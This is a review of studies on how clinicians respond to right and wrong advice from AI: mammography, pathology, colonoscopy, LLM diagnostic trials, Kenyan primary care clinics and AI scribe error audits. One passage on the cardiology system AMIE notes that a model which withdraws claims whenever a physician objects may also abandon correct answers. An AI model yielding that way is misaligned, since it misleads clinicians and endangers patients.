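Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure in a pathology experiment. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, with a 10-second countdown on half the patches in each round. The AI was a real detection model that was very accurate on about half the patches and substantially wrong on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one common genetic test requires. If a pathologist puts a sample above this threshold when it is really below it, the test may miss a mutation and give false reassurance.

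In 560 estimates made with AI, the experts changed their judgment to agree with it 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Those 38 are the 7% of judgments that went from right to wrong. That percentage understates how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment, because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right.

AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, even though more of the switches the AI prompted were wrong than right. The difference between 38 and 29 could be chance, but a smaller average error still doesn't guarantee better decisions when treatment depends on a threshold.

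Wrong advice overturned 19 correct judgments with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference could be chance because the cases were few and the errors varied widely. The researchers didn't test it for significance. The evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI is firmer. Their average reliance, on a 0-to-1 scale similar to the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

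This reliance is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The experts still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own. A countdown on each image does not fully reproduce the pressure of a long queue of cases, so the effect of hurry in a real laboratory may differ.

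More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt most confident tended to have moved closest to its estimate, so confidence was a poor guide to danger. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found something similar among radiology residents. When the AI changed their confidence but not the category they chose, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgment.

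### Rare cancers and rarer AI errors

People who search images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They give up sooner on each image and demand stronger evidence before they report anything. Both habits make sense when "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, but they cause misses. Breast screening readers work in these conditions, interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them without cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

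Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used mammograms from ordinary screening, where the original radiologists had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists read a set in which half the women had cancer. Without AI, they found 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. They weren't told how common cancer was in the set, but the researchers think they gradually noticed and became more willing to recall women. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because the two sets of readings came from different radiologists and the original ones also knew about biopsies and symptoms.

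If the effect is as large as this comparison suggests, readers find more cancers unaided in experiments than they would at work. Two-thirds of the mammograms in the eye-tracking study showed cancer, so readers who found 71% of cancers without AI in that study might find a much smaller share in routine screening. The loss from AI could then be smaller in practice, because readers would have fewer correct detections to lose.

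The loss might be larger when the AI's errors are rare. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an analysis of Norwegian screening data, reports that one widely tested AI gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening. If screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would see a detectable cancer without the highest score in roughly one mammogram in 1,500. In the eye-tracking study, the AI missed a cancer in nearly one mammogram in four. A lower score isn't the same as a missing mark, but the difference in frequency is still very large.

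Readers who see an AI succeed thousands of times may stop looking for its failures. Hall quotes an editorial on the eye-tracking study in which Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist, warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. The readers in that study had little experience working with AI, so they had not had time to develop such habits.

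The experiments above don't show how much worse readers become at catching AI errors as the errors get rarer, because none of them varied how often the AI was wrong. All of them included errors far more often than a clinic would see them, because a realistic rate would require too many images. If the AI scored a detectable cancer too low in one of every 1,500 mammograms, a reader would have to read about 21,000 mammograms to see 14 of these errors.

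### Trials that show a net benefit

Large trials can show whether AI leaves patients better off overall. Earlier software for marking mammograms suggests it may not. Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that US hospitals widely adopted that software before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

Newer systems have done better. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, whose results Sánchez summarises, compared two ways of reading mammograms in 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those with the highest risk score to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support.

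Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings. Sensitivity was 80.5% (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) with AI and 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come from recalling more healthy women.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

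AI support added 1.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening round. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

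Trials of AI in colonoscopy have also found a benefit. The software marks possible polyps on the live video while the endoscopist steers the camera. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues. In the first trial, most of the gain came from adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed bowel cancer, or whether endoscopists who get used to the marks find fewer adenomas without them.

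### Gains and losses on different patients

AI can improve readers' average results while making them worse at reading the cases it gets wrong. Suppose that an AI marks 870 of 1,000 cancers and misses 130, and that readers' detection rate for the missed cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study. The readers then miss about 42 cancers that they would have found alone. If the marks raise their detection rate for the other 870 by 10 points, they find 87 more, a net gain of 45, but the women who benefit are not the ones whose cancers are now missed. A gain of only about 5 points on the marked cancers would offset the loss, because the AI marks nearly seven times as many cancers as it misses.

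Readers can also lose more from missing marks than they gain from correct ones. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the AI alone missed 31% of the cancers. The readers were alert because the set contained many cancers, and unaided they already found most of those the AI caught. Their total number of correct decisions still rose with the AI, from 562 to 610 out of 758, because they cleared many more healthy women. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer.

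MASAI provides some evidence that such losses were not large. Mammograms that the AI scored as low risk went to a single radiologist, who knew the score and had little reason to expect cancer. If radiologists had missed many more cancers than usual on these mammograms, some would have surfaced as interval cancers, but the overall interval cancer rate did not rise. However, that rate also includes the effect of gains on high-scored mammograms, which could have offset any losses on low-scored ones.

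Researchers could separate the two by running the same AI on the control group's mammograms and comparing how many low-scored cancers radiologists found per 1,000 women in each group. A lower rate with AI support would show a loss that is not visible in the average. The colonoscopy trials have the same gap, because the adenoma detection rate counts patients in whom endoscopists found an adenoma and does not measure growths that both they and the software missed.

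## How clinicians respond to right and wrong advice from language models

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking again at the marked spot. A diagnosis from an LLM usually comes with a paragraph of reasons, and a clinician may check every reason and find it true even though the diagnosis is wrong.

### Why reasons are harder to check than a mark

Suppose a patient arrives short of breath. An LLM suggests heart failure, citing leg swelling and a raised level of BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. The clinician can confirm in seconds that both findings are in the record, but a blood clot in the lung can also produce both. To check the diagnosis itself, the clinician has to think of other diseases that would explain the findings, work out what would tell them apart, and look for anything the model left out. The record might show that only the left leg was swollen,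 which suggests a clot, while the model's text mentions only "leg swelling". A clinician who discovers this has more or less worked through the case from the start.

Verifying an LLM's diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. A busy clinician is likely to check only the cited facts, which is easier, and may become more confident in a wrong conclusion because those facts were right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research in which people deferred to a system more often as its output became harder to verify.

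A model's explanation can also help a clinician catch an error. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that an explanation, unlike an answer alone, lets physicians examine the rationale for a diagnosis, though the effect may depend on the explanation's format. Fluent wording may make people defer more, whatever the content. Sánchez calls this plausible but notes that nobody has tested it directly.

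### Planted errors and trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an LLM's advice to see whether physicians who knew about such errors would still follow the wrong advice. They ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated three weeks before recruitment began.

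The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half were offered the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

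| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians shown planted errors named the correct top diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, a drop of about 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the accuracy of those who didn't consult it, the drop among those who read the flawed advice was about 41 points. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the averages understate how much a wrong recommendation affects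 a physician who reads it.

However, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap is harm from the wrong advice and how much is help that the second group didn't receive. *Cognitive reshaping* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had a baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

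Wrong advice still affected physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training might have halved the effect or done nothing. A later trial tested whether cues about the advice's accuracy would help similar physicians.

The planted errors also differ from an LLM's own errors. The researchers chose which cases would contain errors, and physicians with error-free advice got nine in ten diagnoses right, so most of these cases were probably not very difficult. Real models tend to fail on cases that clinicians also find hard, and those errors would be harder to catch. Half of the study's cases also contained an error, which gave an attentive physician more reason for suspicion than ordinary use might.

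### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how physicians reach diagnoses, object that wrong information from a colleague also misleads physicians. On this view, Qazi and colleagues may have measured how wrong information affects anyone who has reason to trust its source, rather than a particular susceptibility to errors from AI.

The experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the objection, because wrong advice did about as much harm when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. If the source makes little difference, the problem lies in how physicians weigh plausible advice in general, and teaching them to be wary of AI in particular may not help much. This would fit the result in Pakistan, but that trial had no untrained group, so it can't confirm this explanation.

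The objection doesn't reduce the harm, since a patient with a wrong diagnosis is no better off because a colleague could have caused the same mistake. Automation bias is also defined as checking machines too little, whether or not people check each other more carefully. The disagreement matters more for the remedy. A trial could settle it by adding a group of physicians who receive the same paragraphs of wrong advice, presented as a colleague's opinion. Gaube and colleagues made a similar comparison, but not with an LLM that physicians could choose whether to consult.

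Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also propose a four-zone framework for when a clinician should defer to AI. Deferring is sometimes right, such as when the model is more accurate on a certain kind of case and the clinician has no good way to check its answer. To apply the framework, a clinician has to know on which cases the model is more accurate, which is hard to judge from the model's tone.

### How much of the agreement is coincidence

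A clinician and an AI can reach the same wrong diagnosis independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often the two would agree without the physician seeing the AI's suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. A diagnostic assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but it displayed them in only 140 consultations, chosen at random, and kept them hidden in the other 120.

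The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (57%). Physicians also matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where it was hidden from them, so in most of the matching cases they would probably have made the same error without seeing it. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = 0.09), which is compatible with substantial over-reliance and with none.

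The background agreement may be higher than it would be with a tool that reads test results or a referral letter, because this assistant's only input was the conversation. A physician pursuing the wrong disease would ask about its symptoms, so the assistant would have mostly those answers to work from.

Physicians' agreement with correct suggestions is just as informative. The table is based on the assumption that the assistant's main suggestion was right in every consultation the researchers did not classify as wrong.

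| Assistant's main suggestion | Physician agreed, suggestion hidden | Physician agreed, suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Seeing the assistant's suggestion raised these physicians' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong, so there was little sign that they could tell good suggestions from bad ones. They still gained on balance because the assistant was right in almost two-thirds of the consultations.

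On the same assumption, the published totals give a rough estimate of the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice, which Qazi and colleagues could not measure. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis was right in about 14 of 47 consultations (30%) with the suggestion hidden and 6 of 51 (12%) with it shown. These are small numbers from 13 people, and the researchers did not report this comparison.

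In the study's main result, physicians, who could submit up to three diagnoses, included the correct one in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The benefit was greatest in the hardest quarter of cases, at 44 percentage points, while in the easiest quarter physicians did 8 points worse with the assistant. This pattern may not justify deferring more on hard cases and less on easy ones, because the researchers defined a case as easy if physicians had done well on it without help, and each case had on average only three unassisted consultations. Some cases will have counted as easy through luck, and assisted physicians would seem to do worse on those even if the assistant had no effect.

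Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, which is consistent with physicians spending time reading and checking. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Physicians in both conditions also worked without their usual reference sources, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would in a real clinic.

### Harmful and helpful advice in Kenyan clinics

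Evidence from real consultations comes mainly from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, without identifying the patient, and returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations over three months.

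Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. Each record contained the note before the advice, the advice and the final note. The physicians judged that the LLM had given actively harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%). It most often recommended an inappropriate drug or failed to mention an important alternative diagnosis. Some errors came from a lack of local knowledge. The model expanded "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

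Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the remaining 48 (42%). This percentage is not a catch rate, because a clinician can fail to act on bad advice without noticing that it is bad. In 62% of all the reviewed consultations, clinicians made no changes in response to the LLM. If they had ignored harmful advice at the same rate, with no ability to recognise it, about 72 of the 115 harmful outputs would have had no effect, compared with the actual 48.

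Some of the 48 must still have been real catches. In one case the researchers describe, a clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation and made the correct diagnosis and referral. Other clinicians may have closed the window without reading the advice, or disliked it for a reason unrelated to its danger. Nobody recorded their reasons, so the catch rate could be anywhere from close to zero to roughly 42%.

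The 67 cases of adoption are uncertain in the opposite direction, because they may overstate how often the LLM misled clinicians. When the researchers later audited the advice they had classed as a major safety concern, they found that much of it consisted of omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's note. In such cases, the clinician had already made the error and the LLM failed to correct it. The ratings were also partly subjective, and a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

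Clinicians ignored good advice much more often than they adopted bad advice. Reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the original notes, nearly five times the number of harmful LLM outputs. Clinicians removed or reduced the risk in 118 consultations after seeing the advice. In another 362, they kept a potentially harmful plan even though the LLM had given helpful guidance, which is more than five times the number of harmful suggestions that reached a final note.

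Agweyu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 58% includes every case in which the final note at least partly reflected a harmful suggestion, even if the clinician had written it first. The 22% seems to be the 118 consultations as a share of the 547 risky notes, and a consultation counted only if the clinician changed the plan enough to make the patient safer. This is a stricter test than the one for harmful advice, so the real difference is probably smaller.

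In a parallel study, clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its suggestions did not fit their setting, such as when it recommended a drug that was unavailable. These visible but harmless mistakes may have led them to ignore important advice.

### A trial of the same tool with patients

Penda then changed the tool to read notes automatically as the clinician wrote them. It showed a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomized trial of this version. The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers the tool and left 51 without it, so all of a clinician's patients were in the same trial group. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

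The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which patients' clinicians had the tool, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

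Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

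The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Reviewers who examined 2,000 of the consultations found better diagnoses and treatment plans among clinicians with the tool. But 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so better plans had little room to improve the main outcome.

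The trial also provides the most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to an LLM that disagrees with them. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which appeared when the LLM judged that something in the clinician's note was wrong or harmful:

| | Number of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
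| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's decision justified | 284 |
| Clinician's decision not justified | 716 |

The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions to follow or not follow the advice unjustified. Over-reliance can account for only a small part of these, because at least 634 of them concerned advice that the panel considered sound, even if every decision about neutral or unsafe advice was unjustified. Refusal doesn't explain most of these 634 either, since clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases. If the panel accepted full adherence to sound advice as justified, clinicians followed the advice only partly in at least 402 of the unjustified decisions. They might, for example, have added a suggested test but kept the wrong drug.

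These figures cover only cases with red alerts, where the LLM found a serious problem, so they don't describe consultations in general. The panel may also have been too hard on the clinicians. Experts who have just rated advice as appropriate are likely to disapprove when a clinician leaves part of it out, and a written record won't always show that a patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it. Even if the panel was wrong about half of the 716 decisions, clinicians left a great deal of good advice unused. Under the break-even condition, a team with a mostly accurate model can't do that very often and still break even.

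With only 42 unsafe outputs among the 1,000, the review says much less about how well clinicians catch wrong advice.

### Good answers that physicians did not use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of LLMs in diagnosis, had already found the same failure to use good advice. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading model, as well as conventional resources, and the rest had conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% according to Sánchez, and 16 points higher than the physicians without AI in the trial's adjusted estimate.

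Over-reliance can't explain the disappointing result, because physicians who copied GPT-4's answers would have scored much higher than these physicians did. Either they did not get good answers from the model or they did not use the ones they got. A physician who has to question a chatbot may mention only the findings that fit a diagnosis they already favour, and will then get a worse answer than someone who enters the whole case. In Pakistan, by contrast, physicians were offered finished recommendations.

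GPT-4 also saved little time. Physicians spent a median of 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one, we would not expect physicians who checked GPT-4's answers to save much time.

Later trials mostly found that an LLM helps clinicians, though less than the model's own performance would allow. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about treatment and testing for five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, according to a summary by O'Sullivan and colleagues, who ran the cardiology trial described below. Everett, Bunning and colleagues found a somewhat larger gain in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, although their 70 clinicians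 still scored below the AI alone. The gain may have been larger partly because the researchers built the AI into the clinicians' workflow as a collaborator instead of letting clinicians consult it as they pleased.

Medical Economics links the remaining gap to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. About 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The same physician can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias. They may dismiss the model when it is right because they already have a firm diagnosis, then accept its wrong answer on a case where they have no firm opinion, and an average score would hide both errors.

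### A cardiology trial in which physicians reported the AI's errors

The strongest evidence that specialists can use an LLM without being misled comes from a trial with real patients' records. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental Google system, on the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Both could look at the original scans and heart traces, while AMIE had only the written reports. Subspecialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

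Clinically significant errors appeared in 13.1% of the assessments cardiologists made with AMIE and 24.3% of those they made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of assessments with AMIE and 37.4% without it. AMIE therefore helped the cardiologists avoid more mistakes than they adopted from it.

The researchers also say that cardiologists identified most of AMIE's hallucinations, or made-up statements. The cardiologists reported no hallucination in 91.6% of cases and a clinically significant one in 6.5%. But these were the cardiologists who used the tool, so the count would leave out any made-up finding they believed. To calculate a catch rate, the researchers would have needed someone else to check AMIE's output against the records and count all the hallucinations. The blinded subspecialists' ratings provide some indirect reassurance, because a significant hallucination that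 remained in an assessment should have counted as an error. Even so, some of the errors found in 13.1% of assessments could have come from AMIE.

The cardiologists reported errors that they could detect by checking AMIE's claims against patient records. In one case, AMIE described a scan as showing excessive muscle ridges in the heart's main pumping chamber. The cardiologist could check the scan report, which didn't mention them, and AMIE withdrew the claim when challenged. In another, AMIE flagged two different values for how well the heart pumped as a sign that one of the tests must be wrong. The cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had received treatment between the tests. AMIE could not have identified this because it didn't have the test dates.

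In both cases the cardiologist had a source of information independent of the LLM's text and, judging by the results, time to consult it. The Kenyan clinicians had a median of 11 minutes for the whole consultation. AMIE readily withdraws claims, but a model that gives way whenever a physician objects may also abandon a correct answer. The trial reports corrections of hallucinations but did not test what happens when the physician is wrong.

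### Notes that showed no trace of copying

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a hospital specialist and then writes a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The Chinese trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals, and it looked for deference to PreA by comparing what physicians wrote. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes when they had not.

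Such short consultations might encourage specialists to copy the LLM's content, so the researchers tested whether a statistical classifier could distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. The classifier did little better than guessing, and the researchers also found no significant differences in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the LLM's content.

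The evidence on literal copying is reassuring, but the researchers had made copying difficult. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, to stop them from pasting it into their notes, and looked at it for an average of 15 seconds. A hospital that puts the same report next to the note in its records system, with a button to insert it, might well get a different result.

The classifier would also probably miss the most important kind of deference, which is accepting a wrong diagnosis. It looks for consistent differences between two large sets of notes. If PreA suggested a wrong diagnosis for one patient in 50 and the specialist accepted it every time, only 2% of the notes would change, and each would still read like an ordinary specialist's note. Many notes recorded no diagnosis, and those that did agreed with PreA's report more than nine times in ten, which left few disagreements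 to show how specialists respond to a wrong suggestion. The researchers could test for this deference more directly by having experts identify the reports with a wrong diagnosis, then checking how often the same mistake appears in the specialist's note, compared with notes for similar patients whose specialist saw no report.

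## Checking notes, summaries and messages that a model drafted

The specialists in the Chinese trial read a chatbot's report but wrote their own notes. An AI scribe drafts the note, and the clinician only has to read, correct and sign it.

### How errors get into a drafted document

An AI scribe drafts a note from a recording of the consultation. Models also draft discharge summaries from patients' charts and replies to patients' messages. A clinician reviews the draft, signs or sends it, and may be held responsible for it later. The next clinician or model then treats the text as fact.

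Some errors begin with inaudible speech. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation in which the patient's name was inaudible and the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

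Other errors occur even when the recording is clear. One scribe attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. In another case, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

A scribe can also leave something out. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the resulting advice, not the diagnosis. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. The clinician must either remember the consultation or go back to the source. A family doctor who signs the note straight after the visit can rely on memory, but a hospital doctor who signs a summary of a two-week stay mostly has to check the source.

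Clinicians do make many corrections to AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, analysed 713 edits in 200 notes from a Californian health system. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses, but only 7.2% concerned style. One edit replaced "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra with 500 mg. However, the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and compared drafts with final notes rather than with recordings, so the study can't show how many errors remained.

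Errors that clinicians miss when signing a note can spread, because clinicians copy much of each note from earlier ones. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study, long before AI scribes, that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive hospital notes. An invented allergy may therefore turn up in several later notes, which look like independent confirmation. A clinician who carefully checks a model's summary against the chart will then find the allergy there and conclude that the summary is right. Catching the error at that point takes a source outside the chart, such as the patient. In the London case, it was the patient who said that he didn't have diabetes.

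### A census of three AI scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 simulated consultations through three commercial AI scribes in June and August 2026 and collected 565 notes. The consultations were mock UK primary care visits with actors, simulated US visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote.

Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a specific kind of error and once for anything else, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these candidates with the transcript, under instructions to reject any candidate they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Because several searches could report the same error, the researchers estimate that the findings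 represent about 265 distinct errors.

The five largest groups were:

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines wrong or missing | 111 | 33 | Half the prescribed dose of paracetamol |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | John Smith recorded as a woman |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | Advice recorded without the diagnosis behind it |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" turned into a specific date |
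| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | A rash "examined" during a telephone call |

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a clinic might have supplied the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still contained an error. The rate ranged from 21.3% for one scribe to 42.3% for another, but the comparison isn't fair because the best performer received transcripts while the other two worked from audio.

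Of the 617 findings graded on a written scale, 476 were critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The critical share would be lower among all the scribes' errors, because the process discarded minor ones.

Two clinicians checked small samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted candidates, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. However, they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Together they upheld 45 of 46 candidates, so either nearly all the candidates were real errors or clinicians who are shown a flagged error tend to agree with the flag, which would be automation bias.

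Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits from a finding that scribes make many errors. They used none of their commercial products in the census and have published their prompts and findings, but outsiders can't fully verify the results without the notes and the names of the scribes, which remain unpublished.

The census doesn't show whether AI scribes make more errors than people do, because no clinician wrote notes on the same consultations. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* describes a study that compared the two, and human notes scored higher in all five simulated cases. For a patient with back pain, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, as we would expect if they left things out. But the scale may be unreliable.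 Fox and colleagues cite a test of an earlier version of it in which two ratings of the same notes hardly correlated.

### Why counts of errors disagree

The census also shows how much an error rate depends on the reviewer's standard. Fox and colleagues had the stricter of their two models review 1,295 of the candidate errors again, this time accepting anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. It accepted 79.0% of the candidates under this lenient instruction, compared with 9.3% under the strict one. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

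The number of omissions found depends particularly on the standard used, because someone has to decide what the note should have contained. In earlier audits, human reviewers classed 54% to 86% of scribes' errors as omissions, compared with 23.1% in the census. The census models accepted only 6.1% of proposed omissions, partly because they counted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in the wrong section. The census therefore probably understates omissions by a working clinician's standards.

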